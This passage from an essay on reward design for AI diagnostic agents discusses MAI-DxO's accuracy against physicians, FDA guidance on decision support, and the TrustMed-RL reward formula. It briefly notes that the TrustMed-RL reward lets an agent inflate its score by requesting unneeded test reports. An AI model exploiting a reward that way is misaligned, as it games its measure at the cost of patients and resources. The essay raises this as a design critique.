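Urgent cases are harder because a doctor whose patient may be having a heart attack has little time to read an explanation, whatever order it follows. The FDA's view is that software intended for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), though the FDA doesn't say when a decision counts as time-critical. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.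 Covington notes that the guidance covers only software for health professionals, so it does little to settle the regulatory status of an agent that advises patients directly.

### A system that outscored physicians

The main argument against imitating doctors is that they may be the wrong standard. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. The report also says that the system scored 80% on emergency department cases and physicians scored 47%.

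If a machine can do so much better than these physicians, rewarding it for behaving like them might limit its performance. Such a reward could discourage an unusual but informative first test, or make an agent keep looking for alternatives after it has found the answer.

But MAI-DxO does draw on how doctors work. DoNews' *顶刊给"AI医生"正名* (2026) describes how a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as evidence arrives. Another chooses up to three tests per round, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the costs, and the last checks the reasoning for contradictions.

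In one of the study's cases, a patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation with several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The researchers found that GPT-5 and another model, o3, sometimes stuck to a mistaken first impression when working alone. The doctor who argues back in MAI-DxO is meant to prevent this.

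Microsoft copied the remedies that medicine recommends for doctors' errors, such as a differential and a second opinion. The large gap between the system and physicians doesn't show whether this structure helped, because the two differ in many other ways, most obviously in knowledge. A language model has read about far more rare diseases than any general physician, and the research on experts suggests that such knowledge matters more than the order of reasoning. Only a comparison of the same model with and without the doctor-like structure could show how much the structure helps or hurts.

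The comparison also favors the machine. Park's report mentions an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas specialists or a team would handle cases this hard in a hospital. Working conditions matter, since reference materials alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points. In an earlier version of the comparison, reported in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians had no access to references or colleagues and scored 19.9%, against 85% for the system. Published puzzles also differ from the cases in an ordinary clinic, where many patients have something minor. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess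 Medical Center in Boston.

A second reply is that imitation may make the system somewhat less accurate but is still worthwhile when a doctor makes the final decision, because the doctor may follow the system more often. If a system is right 83% of the time, and a physician who is right 36% of the time alone follows it in half of cases, the formula for trust gives a combined accuracy of about 60%. If a more doctor-like version is right only 78% of the time but the physician follows it in 80% of cases, the combined accuracy rises to about 70%.

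The reply therefore makes sense, but it depends on the third premise. The acceptance rates are invented. If physicians would follow a clearly explained system just as often whatever order it worked in, giving up five points of accuracy would bring no benefit.

### Rewarding results and leaving the order free

A middle position is to reward the agent for what it achieves and how accurately it states its confidence, but not for following a particular sequence of thoughts. A correct diagnosis earns reward, each test reduces it, and a proper scoring rule evaluates the agent's stated probabilities. The agent can then explore for ten turns or order the decisive test immediately, whichever works better for the patient. LA-CDM, the two-agent system trained on abdominal cases, comes close to this.

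Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, add a condition about evidence. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on published rare-disease cases, in which it interviews the patient, orders tests and asks specialists to interpret images. If $q$ is the credit for the diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and $e$ is the share of the available imaging records for which the agent has obtained a specialist's report, the reward is

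$$R = q\,\big(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{e}\,\big)$$

A fully correct diagnosis receives a reward of 0.10 if the agent collects no reports, 0.55 if it collects a quarter of them, 0.74 for half and 1 for all. A wrong diagnosis receives no reward, however many reports the agent collects.

The trained model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, 12.4 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. When Zhan and colleagues counted a diagnosis as a success only if the model had also obtained at least half of the supporting test evidence, it scored 32.5%, 6.8 points more than GPT-4o. Physicians read 200 of its consultations that had ended in an accepted diagnosis, and gave 83% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Because they saw no consultations with a rejected diagnosis, we can't tell whether they would have noticed a well-presented mistake.

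The reward still encourages thoroughness, one habit associated with careful doctors. An agent that is certain of the diagnosis after one of four reports can raise its reward from 0.55 to 1 by requesting the other three. Norman calls thoroughness a poor measure of expertise, and real tests carry costs and risks. The agent also isn't entirely free to choose the order of its steps, because the simulator moves each consultation through set phases, from history-taking to tests to a conclusion.

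A reward can leave the order of questions free and still account for urgency. If a designer wants the agent to ask about heart attacks early, the reward can include a penalty for each turn on which a patient's heart attack goes unrecognised. This delay matters to the patient, and the agent can learn which questions reduce it.

An agent can also make its work readable after it has finished asking questions. When Sanghvi and colleagues had a summariser rewrite the conversation as a clinical narrative before each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.9%. The diagnosing model evidently benefited from having the same kind of evidence better organised. A clinician might benefit too, and the agent would not have to ask its questions in the order the clinician wants to read the answers.

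The middle position brings back the problem that process rewards were meant to solve, because it is hard to tell from a reward at the end which questions were useful. Potential-based shaping can help. If the potential is the log-probability of the true disease, set to zero at the end of the episode, the agent gets feedback after every answer and the best policy stays the same.
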